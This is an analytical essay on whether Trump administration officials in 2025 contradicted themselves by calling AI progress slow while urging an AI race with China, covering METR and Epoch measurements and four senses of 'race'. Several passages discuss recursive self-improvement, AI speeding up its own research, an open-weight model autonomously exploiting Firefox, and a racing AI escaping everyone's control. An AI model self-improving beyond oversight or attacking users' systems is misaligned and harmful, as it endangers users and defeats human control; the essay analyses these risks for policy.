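# Calling AI Progress Slow While Calling for an Urgent AI Race with China

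## The 2025 dispute and the people in it

In 2025, officials in the second Trump administration and technology investors close to them said artificial intelligence had turned out less dangerous than some had warned, since human-level AI was not about to arrive and no system was improving itself beyond human control. They also said the United States was in an AI race with China and had to win it. In their view, winning required large data centers, a campaign to sell American AI abroad and, by November, a federal science program that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. The same officials opposed new safety laws for the companies building the most powerful AI systems. Critics say these positions are inconsistent.

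Sometimes one person made both claims in the same text. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, published a post of about 600 words on X. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong and said twice that competition among American companies helps America win the AI race.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There is no agreed list of the companies at the frontier. Sacks counted five American ones. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, could not tell which five he meant, because eight firms could arguably be counted.

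Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, traces several. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The researchers who popularized the term in the early 2000s meant an AI that could reliably do any cognitive task a competent person can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Someone could therefore expect AGI fairly soon by OpenAI's definition and much later by Gubrud's.

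Takeoff is a period in which AI improves AI, so capability rises very fast. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer can have many copies of it design a successor. The successor is better at the same work, so each round goes faster than the last. "Rapid takeoff" means the rise takes months or less. In the version Sacks attacked, the leading model also leaves every competitor behind. Researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement and the surge that might follow an intelligence explosion. AGI could arrive without either if the remaining research proved slow even for very capable machines.

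In this dispute, safety rules are laws that require frontier developers to address severe harms through measures such as testing, incident reporting, audits or government review before release. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is the main American example. Rules on copyright or children's use of chatbots are separate, and a politician can back them while opposing safety rules.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to certain countries, in this case mostly China. They restrict foreign buyers, while safety rules restrict domestic developers, so a person can support either without the other. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for chip controls in 2025 on the grounds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek answers to an authoritarian government. Sacks, by contrast, oversaw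 a loosening of the Biden administration's restrictions on AI chip shipments to China, according to Nandita Bose of Reuters.

### The speakers

Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. He co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. Donald Trump chose him as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, December 5, 2024). When he began advising the White House, his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

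Sacks was a special government employee, a status that caps service at 130 days of work in any 12 months. Only days worked count toward the cap, so he could stay for more than a year. On 26 March 2026 he said on Bloomberg Television that his time was up, and an administration official confirmed it the same day (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory committee of industry and academic figures. He kept making the same argument after leaving, and in June 2026 he said that the country could lose the race if it reviewed AI the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

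Sriram Krishnan was the senior White House policy adviser on AI. He had worked at Microsoft, Facebook, Snapchat, Yahoo and Twitter, and from 2021 until November 2024 he was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. Sacks recruited him. The fullest account of his time in government is the Revolving Door Project's hostile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The group, which tracks the movement of people between industry and public office, says he helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan, a later policy framework for Congress and the order against state AI laws. On 6 June 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, as NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026) and the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026)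 reported. Sacks said that Krishnan would keep advising from outside.

Michael Kratsios was Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had the lead role in writing the Action Plan. In March 2026 he became co-chair of PCAST alongside Sacks. The plan's organizing author was Dean Ball, an adviser on Kratsios's staff who left the government in August 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an exit interview, Ball describes an office of perhaps 25 or 30 people that collected comments from every agency and settled the conflicts among them. Anyone accusing "the administration" of inconsistency has to allow for the fact that the best-known statements about AGI and the main strategy document came from partly different people.

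The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, matters here mostly for his money and access. The Revolving Door Project reports that he and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee in the 2024 campaign and $12.5 million to one that backs the crypto industry. In August 2025 their firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with over $100 million. According to Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable*, the network aims to discourage politicians from regulating AI. The White House named Andreessen to PCAST on 25 March 2026, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

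The people whom Sacks calls doomers mostly call themselves advocates of AI safety. They think AI could become capable enough to threaten humanity and that the industry needs more regulation before then. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Most said they now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had a year before, but they still wanted stronger regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence", and Toner thought even AGI within 30 years would require a great deal of work now.

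Members of another camp, usually called AI ethics, tend to think that people overstate the speed of AI progress. They still favor regulation because of the harms AI already does. So a belief in slow progress did not by itself determine which side someone took in the argument about law.

### July to December 2025

The main events fell within five months.

- 23 July: the White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, a strategy of 23 pages with executive orders alongside it, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted. At an event the same day Trump declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.
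- 7 August: OpenAI released GPT-5, its first model in more than two years to carry a new whole number.
- 9 August: Sacks published his post. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* dates it to the Saturday, two days after GPT-5.
- Last week of August: Krishnan wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".
- 24 November: Trump signed the order that set up the Genesis Mission, the science program likened to the Manhattan Project.
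- 11 December: Trump signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. Krishnan stood beside him in the Oval Office, and later said that the order would help the country to lead in the AI race.

GPT-5 did much to set the mood in August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations very high by saying that the model felt like an expert with a doctorate in every subject and had made him feel useless by comparison. The launch went badly. The router, which decides which version of the model answers a question, was faulty, usage limits were tight, and users disliked the new personality. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things". He had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer, as Goldman records, he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

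People disputed from the start whether the disappointment was evidence about AI progress. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* attributed much of it to the name. It argued that the public had learned to expect a much bigger model with each whole number, but GPT-5 was not much bigger, so nobody should have expected a great leap. It also pointed out that GPT-5 was on the existing trend in measurements by METR, a research organization that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The newsletter warned that policymakers might hear only that AI was slowing down, and that the launch might have given Sacks, among others, a false sense of security.

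Krishnan was responding instead to Ball, who had just left government. Ball had said that most people in the administration considered an intelligence explosion overblown and unlikely, and that this skepticism was widespread in the White House, not limited to one or two people with X accounts. Around the same time, Krishnan said that winning required the largest possible market share for the "American AI stack", meaning US-made chips, cloud services, models and applications, promoted abroad as a package.

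The race with China was official policy before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with GPT-5 cannot have produced it. After the launch, people claimed more loudly that the warnings had failed.

### The charge and the obvious reply

The charge, which can be called the consistency critique, is that an official cannot consistently play AI down to oppose safety rules and play it up to justify national mobilization. If AGI is not near and AI is not about to run out of control, then AI is one valuable technology among others, and an urgent national race over it needs some further justification. If AI is so powerful that the country must mobilize to stay ahead of China, it is also powerful enough to call for legal safeguards against severe harm.

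Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a cautionary forecast of rapid takeoff, called the statements by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". The consistency critique is milder. It concerns only whether an official's positions fit together, which does not depend on whether the official is sincere.

The obvious reply is that a technology can matter greatly without running out of control. Governments competed hard over the jet engine, though nobody feared that it would redesign itself. Sacks left room for this reply in his post. He praised strong gains in quality, usability and price, said only that they were not apocalyptic, and added that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), largely agreed. He was pleased with GPT-5 and thought that it counted against the extreme scenarios, both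 utopian and destructive.

How well the reply works depends on what the speakers meant by "slow" and "race". Someone who says only that there is no takeoff can still expect AI to change armies and economies within a few years, but that expectation is much harder to defend for someone who says progress has stalled. "Race" is also unclear, and Axios complained after Trump's July speech that the contest had no clear prize or finish line. A country that hurries to build AGI first has to believe that it can be built, but a country can want to sell the most chips without believing in AGI at all.

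## Four meanings of slow progress

In 2025 someone who said that AI progress was slow could have meant any of four things.

- Plateau: capabilities have stopped improving.
- Diminishing returns: each increase in scale, meaning the computing power and data that go into training a model, buys a smaller improvement than the last.
- No imminent AGI: AGI is not near, and no takeoff is under way.
- Convergence: the leading models have reached roughly the same level as one another.

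A plateau would make imminent AGI very unlikely, but otherwise the claims are largely independent. Five companies can release nearly equal models that all improve quickly. A company can also get less from each extra dollar and still improve its models every year by increasing its spending.

### Who claimed what

Sacks claimed that the leading AI models were converging, and he used this as evidence that no takeoff was under way. In his August post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in full, he wrote that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another with each release, and that models were specializing in different areas, such as coding or math. He reasoned that this leapfrogging should be impossible in a rapid takeoff, because the leader would have pulled away.

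He also argued that the models lacked autonomy. He wrote that they were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and someone to verify the output. He therefore thought predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI. None of this amounts to a plateau, and Sacks said he did not mean "to gainsay the progress". He allowed that convergence might end, because the market could shrink to a few companies once the investment boom was over.

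Convergence among the companies doesn't establish his conclusion that there is no takeoff. Leapfrogging is good evidence that no single company has pulled far ahead of the others. But if several companies used AI to speed up their research at the same time, they could all accelerate while staying level with each other. Outsiders also compare released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

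Krishnan's remark that imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" was much shorter, and he said he would write about the subject separately. His claim concerned only AGI, and he did not say that capabilities had stalled or that scaling was producing smaller gains. But he went further on AGI than Sacks, who had left room for the situation to change. Neither man answered the requests for comment that accompanied the interviews Obsolete introduced, so Krishnan's reasons for saying "proven" are hard to assess.

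The best-known case for diminishing returns came from outside government. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, published *GPT-5* (2025) in his newsletter on 9 August, the same day as Sacks's post. In September he published *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025) in the New York Times. He wrote that Musk's Grok 4 had a hundred times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, that people mostly viewed Meta's very large Llama 4 as a failure, and that GPT-5 showed scaling "has lost steam".

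Marcus did not claim a general plateau either. He called GPT-5 a step forward, and in August he explained what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." He thought models were stuck in areas including chess rules, the parts of objects in images, false statements and problems unlike those in the training data.

GPT-5 was an awkward example for Marcus's argument about scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that OpenAI had built it to be efficient and had not scaled it up much, so it could not show what a much larger model would do. Marcus replied to such critics that he was comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and that GPT-5 was surely larger, though OpenAI had not disclosed its size. His examples of Grok and Llama are better evidence, but those models could also have disappointed because the companies that built them made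 mistakes.

Marcus differed from the officials on policy. He thought AGI by 2027 was now a remote prospect, and in the same essay he asked the government to legislate on misinformation, deepfakes, cybercrime and several other harms. He did not call for a race with China. He wanted governments and investors to fund research outside scaling, which he considered a scientifically, economically and politically flawed strategy.

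Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had come closer to claiming a plateau nine months earlier. In a podcast they released on 5 November 2024, reported by Observer (2024), Andreessen said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had once been far ahead of every other model, but that six models were now on par with it and "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Horowitz thought the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was smaller than the steps before it, and concluded that improvement had "really slowed down".

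Andreessen's evidence was about convergence rather than the plateau that the word "ceiling" suggests, since six companies can catch up with a leader whether or not the leader has stopped improving. Horowitz's point is closer to diminishing returns. Andreessen thought one possible cause was that developers were using up the human knowledge available for training, as Berger (2024) reported in *‘We’re running out of human knowledge’ to train AI*. If so, models trained with more computing power would have less new material to learn from. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* described similar reports from people inside the large AI companies, who were seeing diminishing returns to ever-bigger models.

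Neither investor held office at the time, and their firm kept investing. It had set aside $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure that year. By April 2026, Andreessen was describing breakthroughs in reasoning, coding agents and self-improvement in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He still thought utopians and doomers both expected change too soon, but his reason was now the messy reality of eight billion people. That is a claim about how fast people adopt the technology, and it is compatible with very fast progress in the models.

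No official claimed a plateau in the 2025 statements at issue, and Sacks denied one. Commentators such as Cal Newport did entertain the idea that August. His *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* described GPT-5 as marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. A critic who accuses the White House of having said that AI hit a wall misstates the position of both Sacks and Krishnan.

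### What people could know in August 2025

The most useful measurement available at the time was METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of self-contained tasks, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. For a task that takes people *t* minutes, the predicted chance is

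1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success drops and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. People often misread the figure to mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. The tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, because a program can check the answers. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

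GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's log dates the entry to 6 August 2025, so the number was available when Sacks and Krishnan wrote. A forum user, tdko, compared this with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous best, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR had added to its log 112 days earlier. The increase from o3 to GPT-5 was about half in 112 days, equivalent to doubling roughly every 195 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months.

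That calculation uses only two models, and METR's range for GPT-5 was about one hour to almost five. GPT-5 also looks slightly behind the faster pace since 2024, which METR later estimated at a doubling every 109 days on the same tasks. But these numbers show no sign of a plateau.

Mowshowitz made the same point in his reply to Krishnan. He said that GPT-5 was on trend and a very large improvement over the original GPT-4. People had missed the improvement, he argued, because OpenAI and its rivals had released so many models in between. He added that one disappointing release from one company could not show that major progress was years away.

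Mowshowitz's other objection was about the word "imminent". He thought Krishnan's claim reasonable if it meant within six months or perhaps a year, but complained that people established the claim for this narrow window and then made policy as though AGI were decades off. Even Marcus, when pressed for a number, suggested eight to fifteen years. Legislators need time to pass a law and companies need time to comply, so the chance of AGI over at least several years is what matters for policy. GPT-5 provided little evidence about that chance. Helen Toner told MIT Technology Review, in an interview Obsolete excerpted, that forecasts had moved since ChatGPT from many decades to between a few years and twenty, which makes a delay of a year or so look small.

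Sacks had better evidence for denying a takeoff. *AI 2027*, which forecast a rapid takeoff, predicted that horizons would grow faster than exponentially. tdko noted that GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes at a stricter standard of 80% success, while the forecast's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was also behind the forecast's schedule on a standard coding benchmark. These results are decent evidence against the fastest scenario, but they do not establish Krishnan's claim, because AGI could come within several years without following that curve.

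Convergence had the most support. Marcus, who agreed with Sacks about little else, thought GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, released the month before, and saw no clear technical lead for OpenAI. Mowshowitz accepted that the competition was closer than people had expected, but insisted that the models differed in ways regular users noticed and that all were improving.

### What measurements added by December 2026

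In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. Estimates for older models fell, which made the trend steeper. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 320 minutes. Officials could not have had these numbers in August 2025, so it would be unfair to hold the revision against them.

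The new figures also have weaknesses. METR had actual human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and it later corrected a statistical mistake that affected the measurements. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few hard tasks.

Two outside analyses help show how far to trust the chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier than it looked, but GPT-5 and its successors are past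 that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so claims about the rate of growth are safer than claims about any particular number of hours.

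METR extended the suite again on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the skills that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The models did badly on the new tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Marcus's phrase about progress on some dimensions and not others still fits fairly well, although models have improved a lot at coding and math since he wrote it.

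A second measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, does not rely on human task times. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that it can compare models over time even after they outgrow individual tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set the record with 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) noted that improvement had already sped up after companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024 and that Fable 5.2 was above even this faster trend, but cautioned that it was one data point. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) described a change of method that improved Epoch's estimates of its uncertainty and moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

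Newer models have appeared since. In December, *AI #197*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Mowshowitz found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models, and he kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

The measurement most relevant to takeoff comes from METR's 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control, and most of the benefit came from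 their using AI as an assistant.

In one sense, then, the feedback loop that defines a takeoff had begun. Two years' worth of progress in one year is still far from a rise that takes only months and leaves every competitor behind, and METR's evidence covers only one company. But that evidence weakens Sacks's argument from leapfrogging, because companies were still overtaking one another, as he had described, during the period in which METR found AI speeding up AI research. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic passed Google on a separate index in November.

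The acceleration was also hard to see from outside because the evidence for it came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz granted that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. He thought a naive extrapolation put fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away, but he pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge that extrapolation.

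The investor and writer Ramez Naam thinks such extrapolations are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually work with AI. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and he found that AI can handle only much shorter ones than the charts imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Epoch's attempt to automate its own work supports his view. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff and concluded that the models could not yet do the job.

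Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AGI is near. He does not think AI has stopped improving, and he calls its real-world abilities impressive. By December 2026, the data no longer seriously supported a general plateau, though when AGI would arrive remained uncertain. Krishnan's phrase "effectively proven wrong" was too strong in August 2025, and it looks even less justified after METR's work at Anthropic.

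### Whether slow progress makes safety rules unnecessary

The case for safety rules depends on what models can do to people, and some serious harms need neither AGI nor a takeoff. For example, when a software company publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the underlying flaw and exploit that flaw before the fix reaches users. In 2026, Epoch tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, could do this. Working offline in a sealed test environment and without human input, the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Firefox has more than 200 million users. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers thought a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

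Nobody could have cited this experiment in August 2025, but the general worry already existed. Marcus listed cybercrime among his reasons for legislation while arguing that AGI was far away.

A plateau is the only one of the four claims that the officials did not make, and it would have done the most to reduce the need for rules, provided it came before models gained dangerous abilities. If models had stopped improving in August 2025, they might never have been capable of attacks like the one on Firefox, and there would be little reason to test each new model for unforeseen abilities. If models stopped improving today, the Firefox attack would still be possible and would probably become cheaper.

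Diminishing returns would mostly delay advances in AI and give legislators more time. Suppose each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If training runs grew at that rate, developers would get their tenfold increase about every two and a half years, and models would keep improving at a steady pace. They would still reach a given level of hacking skill, but later than optimists hoped. Legislators could use the extra time to write better rules. Higher costs might also leave fewer frontier companies to supervise.

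The absence of imminent AGI would weaken one argument for safety rules, which is that humans may soon lose control of a system that improves itself. Many advocates of regulation rely on that argument, so Krishnan's claim, if true, would make the most drastic proposals, such as halting frontier development, harder to defend. It has much less bearing on duties to test models for hacking ability or to report serious incidents, because GLM 5.3 did not need general intelligence to break into a browser. Opponents of these duties can reasonably reply that computer-crime law already covers the attacker and that browser makers could deliver their fixes sooner, but neither argument depends on when AGI arrives.

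Convergence probably strengthens the case for rules. Sacks valued it because it keeps one company, alone or allied with the state, from holding all the power, which is a real benefit. But when many developers have similar models, one developer's caution protects the public less. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to approved security customers. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model only six or seven months behind the top closed models in cybersecurity, so such a restriction may hold off other attackers for about half a year. A legal duty could at least bind every American developer at once, but it would not bind a foreign company that publishes its weights. Convergence therefore also gives opponents of American rules their best practical objection.

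## Four meanings of the race with China

In 2025 the phrase "AI race with China" covered at least four different contests.

| Contest | Finish line | Measure of winning | What losing would mean | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-share race | None | Share of the world's chips, models and applications in use | Lost revenue, and Chinese suppliers and standards abroad | Small |
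| Race to AGI | The first AGI | Who builds it first, and by how much | Possibly lasting domination by the winner | Possibly decisive in a rapid takeoff, otherwise small |
| Military and cyber advantage | None | Performance in war, espionage and cyberattack | Weaker deterrence, or defeat | Sometimes large in cyber, small for most weapons |
| Adoption race | None | How much of the economy uses AI, and how well | Slower growth | Very small |

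Only the race to AGI has a finish line. The other three continue for as long as the two countries compete, so winning one means being ahead on some chosen date.

### Market share

Krishnan defined the race more precisely than most officials. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* recounts an interview he gave at an Axios summit in September 2025. He said the aim was for most of the world to use the American AI stack, and that "the metric is market share." He gave both economic dominance and national security as reasons.

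He suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. This would measure AI use more directly than chip sales do. Axios considered the idea aspirational, mainly because use of the Chinese stack is hard to measure. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a company can run one on its own machines without reporting it.

A stack can also combine American and Chinese products. Suppose 80 of every 100 tokens run on American chips and 60 come from American models. Anywhere from 40 to 60 of them could involve both. A factory in Brazil that runs a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on Nvidia chips is a sale for one American company and a lost sale for several others. Token counts are also a poor measure of value, since a model can use thousands of tokens on a trivial question.

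A month's delay matters little in this contest. Governments and companies plan data centers over years, and in June 2025 Sacks looked five years ahead when he described victory. A month could decide a particular contract, and a buyer who has written software for one supplier's chips may stay with that supplier for a long time, but the other supplier would lose only that one customer.

Andreessen described largely the same contest but thought losing it would be much worse. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he argued that China views AI as a means of authoritarian population control and intends to spread it across the world. Andreessen expected it to spread through commercial routes such as 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps. Fortune (2023) reported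 his closing line, "We win, they lose", and his proposal to drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance".

In the same essay he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people, saying a toaster was about as likely to. He feared what a government would do with AI, so his fear did not depend on AGI.

### The race to AGI

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The ideas were that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If all three are true, coming second is worth very little.

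Domination would supposedly come through an intelligence explosion that makes one country's lead grow too fast for the other to close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes analysts' fear that the leader might then use its AI to find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defense. Either would leave the rival without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

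Under Biden, policy came to resemble this picture. Officials tried to slow China by limiting its access to advanced chips, and in January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that "every background conversation" they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Outside government, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. The same year, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly while denying chips to their rivals. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went furthest, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

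Amodei used to be more worried about the race itself. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Rendall and colleagues still hold that view, arguing that countries hurrying to build AGI would cut corners on safety and that the system might escape everyone's control, in which case neither country would win.

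A month could matter a great deal in a takeoff. If a takeoff makes research ten times faster, a country that enters it a month before its rival makes ten months of ordinary progress in that month. Without a takeoff, a month's delay sets a country back about a month. If China was three to six months behind, as Sacks estimated in June 2025, an American delay of half a year could give away the lead just as a takeoff began.

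### Military and cyber advantage

AI can help an army without being general. It can pick out targets in satellite images, guide drones or find flaws in an enemy's software. Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that whichever country "is able to most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would.

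Both men had a commercial interest in defense spending. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Competing with China for military advantage calls for almost the opposite trade policy from competing for market share. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, someone preparing for a war fought with AI weapons will guard the best systems closely, even from neutral countries that might leak them, while someone who wants economic victory will see AI as a product to export, more like oil than nuclear weapons.

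How much a one-month lead matters depends on the weapon. Before a new model changes what an army can do, it has to go through procurement, production and training, which take much longer than a month. Models can be used for cyberattacks sooner. If one side gets a much better hacking model a month early, it can exploit flaws the other side has not yet found to steal data or plant software that stays in place long afterward.

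### Adoption

In the adoption race, the winner is the economy that makes the best use of AI, whoever invented it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that this kind of contest matters most for national power. China's government has set adoption targets. In the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says the AI Plus plan aims to bring AI into 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten.

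A month hardly matters to a hospital or factory that is adopting AI. Reorganizing its work and training its staff takes far longer than the wait for the next model, and it can usually start with a model that is already available.

### How the argument entered American policy

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies began to use that fear the same year. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official came to think the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

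Opponents of regulation soon used the argument too. In 2018, after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, was found to have obtained data on millions of Facebook users, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the arms-race argument in the campaigns against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. None of these disputes was about AGI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already warned that talk of a race made technical precautions less likely, whether or not a race was taking place.

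Others cited the race when asking the government to do more. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to Triolo, the controls grew out of a more general idea of governing AI by controlling access to computing power. Its supporters first worried about misuse by anyone and only later focused on China.

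Transformer traces part of this policy to former CSET staff and to research from CSET and RAND. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both organizations. So the argument had wealthy backers on more than one side, and some of them wanted tighter controls because they feared AGI.

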